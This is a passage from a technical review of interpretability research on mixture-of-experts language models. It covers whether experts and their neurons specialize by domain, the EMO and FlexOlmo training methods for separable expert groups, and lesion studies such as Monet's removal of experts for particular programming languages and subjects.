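Each group's selected neurons were spread unevenly over the experts, and the top tenth or so of experts held 42 to 74 percent of them. The router also tended to favor experts that held unusually many of the neurons selected for the kind of text being processed. This explains how an expert can be used more for some subjects without being devoted to one.

Routing alone does not explain the differences between the sets, because domains tend to use different neurons even inside the same expert. Zhou and colleagues tested this by calculating how much the sets would overlap if every expert ranked its neurons the same way for all domains. For example, if an expert contributed ten neurons to the set for medicine and six to the set for code, all six would also be in the medical set. The overlap between domains would then have been 29 to 49 percent, about twice what they observed.

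### The same tokens in different domains

Since domains have different vocabularies, the neurons might be responding only to particular words. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that appeared in every sample of every group. The table gives the percentage of selected neurons in common.

| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
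|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 74.33 | 23.68 | 85.66 | 48.24 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.77 | 15.23 | 73.62 | 36.27 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.72 | 18.74 | 75.03 | 32.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.13 | 16.33 | 71.67 | 28.82 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.18 | 19.52 | 72.67 | 30.48 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.40 | 19.25 | 72.76 | 30.05 |

In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups doubled, so vocabulary explains a good part of the difference between domains. But the gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 37 percentage points, compared with 51 for all tokens. In the other models, 82 to 91 percent of the gap remained.

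So the same token activates different neurons in different kinds of text. But the control covers only 6 to 11 distinct tokens per model, probably very common ones. As in the tests of words with two meanings, the neurons could also be responding to the surrounding words.

### Removing a domain's neurons

Zhou and colleagues also removed the 10 percent of neurons that mattered most for each group. Without the neurons for code, all six models scored 0.4 percent or less on two programming tests, on which the best models had scored above 90. Removing the neurons for mathematics lowered scores on a test of school mathematics to about 1 percent or less. Removing a random 10 percent of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

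The models need these neurons, but the lesions don't show that the neurons are specific to a domain. The researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain. The removed sets included neurons that also mattered for other domains, and removing the strongest contributors might disrupt any task that requires a long, exact answer. Testing the model without its code neurons on mathematics, and without its mathematics neurons on code, would show whether there is a double dissociation.

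An expert's neurons also change more during training than its routing suggests. The researchers found 240 cases in OLMoE in which the ranking of neurons changed noticeably between successive saved copies of the model, while at most 5 percent of tokens moved between experts. On new text, 209 of these cases still met both conditions. What an expert computes may therefore still be changing after its routing settles, which earlier studies found happens early in training.

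### Experts with a single neuron

Most experts contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, which makes them hard to read directly. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduced each expert to one neuron:

E(x) = f(u · x) v

A rank-1 expert takes the dot product of the hidden state x and its input vector u, applies a simple function f, and adds its output vector v scaled by the result. It is called rank-1 because everything it can add lies along one direction. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix shows which words the expert makes more likely.

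Their models had 8,192 experts in eight layers and about 80 million parameters in total. The researchers inspected the ten most favored words for every expert. One expert's list included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's included London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. But clear cases like these were a minority:

| Type of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear specialist in one category | 15% |
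| Detects one concept and favors another, such as verb stems and their endings | 8% |
| Handles very common tokens and fragments | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

Ternovtsii and Bilak nevertheless call the experts "monosemantic by construction". The design guarantees only a single direction, which can still represent several unrelated concepts. But 15 percent could be too low, because ten words may not reveal the purpose of an output that later layers use in some other way.

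Some of the clear specialists affected the model's predictions as expected. Blocking one expert for time words reduced the probability of such words by 34 percent on relevant prompts, and blocking one for place words reduced their probability by 23 percent. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control, because the router chooses at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts for a token and would rarely have used the random ones. Blocking another expert that the router had chosen would be a better comparison. Changing the output vector of a place expert was more convincing, as it reduced the probability of place words by 46 percent and did not affect unrelated prompts.

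The models were small and trained only on Wikipedia articles, so the percentages may not apply to large models. But the results show that dividing a layer into very small experts is not enough to give each one a clear meaning.

### One task or several?

The three accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert's neurons can each have a clear role even if the router selects the expert for unrelated reasons. This would reconcile their results with the probing results, and it fits the finding that different domains use different neurons in the same expert.

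Researchers still disagree about whether an expert's neurons serve a common purpose. This is hard to settle from descriptions, because a sufficiently general label can make almost any list of functions look like a single task. For example, one OLMoE expert was automatically labeled as completing common abbreviations because it often predicts the second letter of "i.e.". It also continues "j" to form "jungle", "An" to form "Answers" and "C" to form the start of a file path. These could be unrelated features or examples of one task, finishing something after its first letter or two.

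Neurons that respond to different inputs can still have the same effect on the output. One neuron might detect the end of a LaTeX formula and another the end of a Python list, while both make a closing bracket more likely. Lange and colleagues drew this distinction between what activates a neuron and what the neuron affects in small image networks. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the tokens routed to an expert have similar content or need similar processing.

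An experiment could separate these possibilities by testing two apparently unrelated features of the same expert:

1. Collect tokens with each feature that the router sends to the expert, including tokens to which the expert contributes little.
2. Compare the next tokens that the expert favors in the two cases. Use pairs of features from different experts as a baseline.
3. Find the neurons that contribute most for each feature. Remove one set at a time and measure the effect on predictions for both features.
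4. Repeat the lesions with random sets of neurons of the same size from the same expert.

If the expert performs one task with shared neurons, its outputs should be similar for both features, and removing either feature's set of neurons should impair performance on both. If it performs unrelated tasks, its outputs should differ, and removing one set should mainly impair performance on that set's feature. If the outputs are similar but removing each set impairs performance on only one feature, the expert performs one task but uses separate neurons to detect when to perform it.

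## Whether a mixture-of-experts model can be divided by domain

A mixture-of-experts model can use different experts for law and biology without having a separate part for either. Researchers can test whether a group of experts is separable by keeping it and discarding the rest. They can also remove the group and see which other subjects the model gets worse at. Both tests assume that the choice of experts depends on the subject, but one study argues that it hardly does.

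### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts in each layer do most of the work whatever the subject. They call such a group a standing committee. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine groups, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. They identified each layer's committee in four steps:

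1. Run the model on each question and record the weight that the router gives each expert at the last token.
2. Average these weights over the questions in each subject group and rank the experts.
3. Keep the experts that rank among the top k in more than 80 percent of the groups, which here means at least eight of the nine. As before, k is the number of experts the model runs per token.
4. For each remaining expert, calculate its average rank and how much its rank varies between groups. Drop any expert that another one beats on both measures.

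The committees had one to five members and received 14 to 71 percent of the router's weight in their layer. The researchers also compared the top k experts for each pair of subject groups, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts, two subject groups therefore typically share more than seven of their eight top experts, while two random sets would share about one.

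The study also reports that the weight is very unevenly distributed, most of all in Qwen3, which has the most experts. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts get equal weight and close to 1 if one of many gets everything, was 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek and 0.95 for Qwen3. But a model that always used the same k of its N experts equally would have a Gini coefficient of 1 − k/N, which is 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these models. The differences between the models therefore mostly reflect the share of experts each runs per token.

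### Questions that end in the same way

The study's main weakness is that it normally records routing only at the last token. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, for example with "Answer:", and the model then predicts a letter from A to D. Routers often send the same token to the same experts, and in OLMoE's later layers the choice of experts depends mostly on the token the model is about to predict. The overlap in experts between subjects could therefore be high at the last token even if the router separated the subjects perfectly in the body of each question.

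The committees' share of the weight is also too large to be typical of whole texts. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert took 21.5 percent of the weight, although the load-balancing loss pushes each of the 64 experts toward an equal share of 1.6 percent. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that balancing may work against a natural tendency to centralize. A simpler explanation is that each committee is used for one kind of token and other experts are used for the rest of the text.

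To check whether the result depended on multiple-choice questions, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, which received between 12 and 66 percent of the weight in the 14 layers they reported. But they grouped the passages by language, so the test does not show whether subjects share experts.

The members also changed. The web-text committees in those 14 layers had 28 members in total, and only 8 were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so a few experts may be widely used, but most of the membership depended on the kind of text. Membership also depended on k. When the researchers lowered k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39 percent of the original members remained.

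Finally, they removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The intact model answered 39 percent of MMLU questions correctly. This fell to 12 percent when the committee was removed from layer 2, 9 percent for layer 10 and 3 percent for layer 26, while the share of questions with no answer rose from 3 percent to between 36 and 38 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so these much lower scores suggest that the model could no longer give an answer in the required form, as one would expect after removing the experts that handle the end of the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare these results with the effect of removing other experts.

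The study is therefore good evidence that different subjects share experts at the point where the model answers, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the text, where earlier studies of OLMoE found clear differences between domains.

### One pool of experts per document

Different routing does not guarantee separability either. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a standard MoE model and a second model, EMO, whose training encourages groups of experts to work alone. EMO needs no labels for subjects. It relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same domain, and restricts each document to a limited pool of experts during training:

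1. For each token t in a document of T tokens, compute the router's probabilities p over the experts as usual.
2. Average them over the document. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest averages:

   D = top d of (1/T) Σ pₜ

3. Set the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1:

   p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), with the sum over the experts j in D

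4. Run the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities for each token, and weight their outputs by those probabilities.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each document uses a pool of d = 2 of them, and each token goes to k = 1 expert in the pool. A document has two tokens, with routing probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4). The averages are 0.35, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.25, so the pool contains experts 1 and 2. The second token would normally go to expert 4, but within the pool its probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6, so it goes to expert 2. Expert 2 therefore learns from a token it would not otherwise have received.

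If d equals k, every token in a document uses the same experts. If d equals the total number of experts, the model is an ordinary MoE.

The pool conflicts with load balancing over small batches, which made training unstable. EMO therefore uses the large-batch balancing that Qiu and colleagues proposed.

A fixed pool size caused another problem. In a smaller training run, a model that always used pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 percent on MMLU when the researchers kept 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6 percent with all 128, because it had adapted to one pool size. They therefore drew a new pool size d at random for each document, from k to the total number of experts the router can choose. The resulting model scored 37.0 percent with 32 experts and 38.1 percent with all 128.

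### The cost to the full model

The main comparison used two models with the same architecture. Each has about 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token. Every MoE layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert. Both models trained on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a final phase. The table gives their scores in percent with all experts available.

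| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores lower than the standard model on four of the five rows, although Wang, Bhagia and Min describe it as matching that model. Versions of both models trained on only 130 billion tokens show the same pattern, with EMO ahead only on MMLU. The differences are small, but they recur, so the restriction probably does lower scores.

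### Keeping a quarter of the experts

To choose a group of experts for a subject, the researchers ran the model on sample questions, averaged the router's probabilities for each expert, and kept the experts with the highest averages in each layer. They then tested the reduced model on other questions about that subject. For EMO, one sample question was enough to choose the experts if its prompt also contained several worked examples.

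EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15. The standard model starts at 42.4 percent on MMLU, so losing 15 points leaves it at about 27 percent, barely above guessing. Fine-tuning the reduced models did not close the gap. Easy-EP, a more elaborate way of choosing experts, helped the standard model when many experts remained, but the model's performance still fell sharply when few did.

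EMO also failed with small groups of randomly chosen experts, soon scoring no better than guessing. This control matters because a model with many redundant experts could perform well with almost any group of them. A stricter control would test the group chosen for law on biology questions, to show how closely each group is tied to its subject.

The researchers also tried training a standard model on the full trillion tokens and using document pools only in the final phase. The table shows MMLU scores in percent.

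| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout | Pools only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Using pools throughout training worked better than adding them late. But with 32 experts, the model that added them late lost only 3.5 points, compared with about 10 for a model that never used them. Using pools for less than 5 percent of training was therefore enough to produce much of the separability, which suggests that developers could add it to existing models.

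The reported averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, a mix of subjects that don't fit elsewhere. Small groups of experts from EMO did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, but matched or beat those models on the remaining subjects. This makes sense because a group of experts for one domain should not be enough for a mixture of domains. It also limits the practical benefit to tasks with a fairly narrow subject.

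### Groups for health, politics and film reviews

To see what the groups respond to, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. A language model described each cluster. In the standard model, the clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the tokens of one document fell into many clusters. EMO's clusters included health and wellness, US politics and elections, and reviews of films, music, television and books, and most tokens of a document fell into the same cluster.

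Part of this follows from the training method, which makes the tokens of a document share a pool of experts. But the method doesn't require two documents about health to use the same pool, so the model must have learned that similarity during training.

A larger test used 20 million web documents that another project had sorted into 24 domains. For each domain, the researchers averaged the router's activity into one list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity. Most pairs of domains had a similarity above 0.6 in the standard model. In EMO, the similarities were typically below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related domains had more similar routing than unrelated ones. Early layers showed little division by domain in either model.

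One cluster in EMO received the first token of each document, when the model has no context yet, and did not correspond to a subject. By the second token, the model had usually switched to a pattern of experts that often lasted for the rest of the document.

### Confident routing is not enough

Before EMO, *ModuleFormer* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also tried to train an MoE model whose experts could work in separate groups. It divided both the feed-forward layers and the attention heads into modules and used a small two-layer network as the router. Its training objective maximizes the mutual information between tokens and modules, which is highest when the router assigns each token with certainty and uses all modules equally overall.

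A router can fully satisfy this objective just by sorting tokens by word. If it sends every comma to one expert and every "the" to another, it routes each token with certainty, but almost any document needs both experts. EMO's document pools prevent this by making different words in the same document share experts.

The evidence fits this explanation. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than a standard MoE and got much worse once fewer than 40 percent of the experts remained. They say this agrees with the original results, which compared ModuleFormer only with dense models. Their reproduction is not ideal evidence because they developed a competing method, but no better comparison seems to exist.

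### Training one expert per labeled domain

Developers can assign each expert a domain in advance instead of leaving the division to the router. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made several copies of a trained language model and trained each on a different domain, with no communication between them. They then merged the copies into one MoE model and trained it further. The separate training is easy to run in parallel, but the further training needs data from all the domains together and can change what each expert does.

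Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need for joint training, so that organizations could contribute experts without sharing their data. Two of the researchers, Bhagia and Min, later worked on EMO. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on public data and give a copy to each data owner.
2. Each owner builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layers. The owner trains one of them on private data and leaves the other, along with the attention layers, unchanged.
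3. The owner also trains the new expert's row in the router. The row starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it points toward that kind of text from the start.
4. Put all the experts into one model and stack their rows to form the complete router.

Training each copy without the unchanged public expert made the copies drift too far apart to combine well. Since all the new experts learn alongside the same public expert, they stay compatible with it and therefore with each other. But no two private experts ever compete for a token during training. To correct for this, the method gives each one a negative bias b, and prefers expert i to the public expert only if

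rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r · x

where rᵢ is expert i's row, r is the public expert's row and x is the token's hidden state.

The researchers simulated the private data with seven collections: news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. On 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41 percent higher than the public model in relative terms, and about 10 percent higher than separately trained models merged by earlier methods. It also did better than a standard MoE model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. Labeling domains does not have to make a model worse, although Wang, Bhagia and Min argue that fixed domains restrict what a model can learn.

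In FlexOlmo, only one expert and its router row learn from each private collection, so deleting them removes all influence of that collection, which is an unusually strong guarantee. The model may retain some knowledge of the subject, because the public data may cover it too. Deletion can also affect performance on other subjects. On some tests, no single private collection improved on the public model but several experts together did, so an expert can be useful outside its own domain.

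### A router that already knows the domains

Domains may be a poor way to divide the work among experts. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MoE Routing Testbed* by comparing learned routers with one built from known domains. The domains were Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, in equal amounts. The model had a single layer with 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

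Sending every token to the experts for its language gave worse predictions than the learned routers. Digits, punctuation and many names appear in every language, and making each language's experts learn them separately wastes capacity. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to guess the language of each token. They routed by language only the half of the tokens on which the classifier was most confident, and let the learned router assign the rest. This hybrid predicted text better than all the learned routers they tested.

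Partial division by domain therefore worked best, and strict division worked worst. This fits the design of models with shared experts and suggests that ordinary training fails to find a useful division. But languages in different scripts are an extreme case, because a single character often reveals the domain. Legal and biological texts share most of their words, so separate experts might help with a much smaller part of the text.

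The testbed also measures how far learned routing separates the languages on its own. For each expert, it takes the share of tokens that come from that expert's most common language, then averages these shares over all experts. An average of 1 means that each expert receives tokens from only one language, and an even mixture of the eight languages gives 0.125. The measure counts only the tokens that have fixed routing in the hybrid.

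Across 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and batch size, the amount of text over which the router had to balance its experts mattered most. When it balanced them over one sequence at a time, experts could specialize more only if they were used less evenly. Balancing over more text allowed both specialization and even use, and the balancing method then made little difference. In models with 9.6 billion parameters, it also improved predictions, most of all on specialized collections such as scientific papers and mathematics.

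### Removing experts for one language or subject

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) designed *Monet* so that each expert would be small enough to represent a single concept. Each layer has 262,144 experts. Storing them separately would take too much memory, so each expert combines one of 512 parts from one set with one of 512 from another.

The researchers assigned an expert to a domain if the router gave that expert at least twice as much probability on that domain as on any other. They removed all the experts assigned to one programming language from a model trained on code, then tested the model on six languages. The scores are the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

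| Experts removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Removing the Python experts lowered performance on Python and left Java almost unchanged, while removing the Java experts lowered Java by 20.4 points and Python by 5.3. Many other studies lack this kind of double dissociation. However, programming languages differ in their keywords and punctuation, so the model may have lost the ability to write valid Python while keeping most of its ability to solve the problems. That would also explain why performance on the other languages fell so little.

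School and university subjects were harder to separate. Removing the experts for each of 14 subject areas lowered scores in that area by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with an average of about 2.7. Scores in most other subjects changed less, but some shared knowledge was lost. For example, removing the chemistry experts lowered scores by 5.5 points in chemistry and 2.4 in biology.

In OLMoE, no expert met the standard for belonging to one subject, so the researchers instead removed the experts that were most active in each subject. This often hurt performance in unrelated subjects as well. The comparison favors Monet, since its much smaller experts allow more precise removal.

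Removing an expert from Monet also does not delete knowledge from the weights the way it does in FlexOlmo. Each of an expert's two parts is shared with 511 other experts, so removing the expert blocks only that combination, and both parts remain in use elsewhere.

Small experts can also be hard to label. Park and colleagues give the example of two experts that both respond to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". But seven of the ten strongest responses listed for the first expert are to "Water", in the names of agencies such as the San Diego County Water Authority. The expert may respond to regional institutions or to something else these names share, so "bay areas" is at best a partial label.

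In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to make the neurons inside experts easier to interpret by treating an MoE layer as one very wide feed-forward layer in which only a few neurons are active at a time. In their model, MoE-X, neurons within each expert activate less often, and the router tends to select the experts with the fewest active neurons. An early test used chess games, because neurons can be compared with the known position on the board. Making a transformer's feed-forward layers wider and sparser raised an F1 score by 25 percent. This supports the principle behind the design, but it concerns single neurons, not whether groups of experts can work alone.

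### A group that works alone can still be opaque

Keeping a quarter of EMO's experts leaves a model of roughly 3.5 billion parameters, judging by its total and active sizes. A researcher studying how EMO answers medical questions can ignore the other three quarters without much loss, but the selection does not explain how the remaining parameters work. Each selected expert may still contain neurons for unrelated features. The selected experts also depend on the attention layers and the shared expert, which serve every subject.

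Tests that keep only one group of experts also provide little evidence about the effect of removing that group. EMO's MMLU results cover 16 subjects, with a group of 32 experts per layer for each. Each layer has only 128 experts, so an expert belongs to four groups on average. Removing all 32 experts chosen for biology would therefore take away experts that other subjects' groups rely on. Those subjects might recover by using different experts, or they might lose knowledge that only the removed experts held.

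This matters for one use that Wang, Bhagia and Min propose, switching off groups associated with adult content or with biomedical knowledge that people could misuse. Their experiments show that selected groups are nearly sufficient for their subjects. To switch off a subject safely, its group must also be necessary for that subject, and other subjects must be able to do without it. Monet's chemistry experts were only partly necessary for chemistry, and biology also depended on them.

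In one preliminary experiment, the researchers tried changing a group of experts separately. They took 32 experts per layer out of EMO, fine-tuned them as a separate model and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, so the new experts still worked with the others. But it did not do as well as the fine-tuned group alone, which suggests that the other experts still affect how well a group works.
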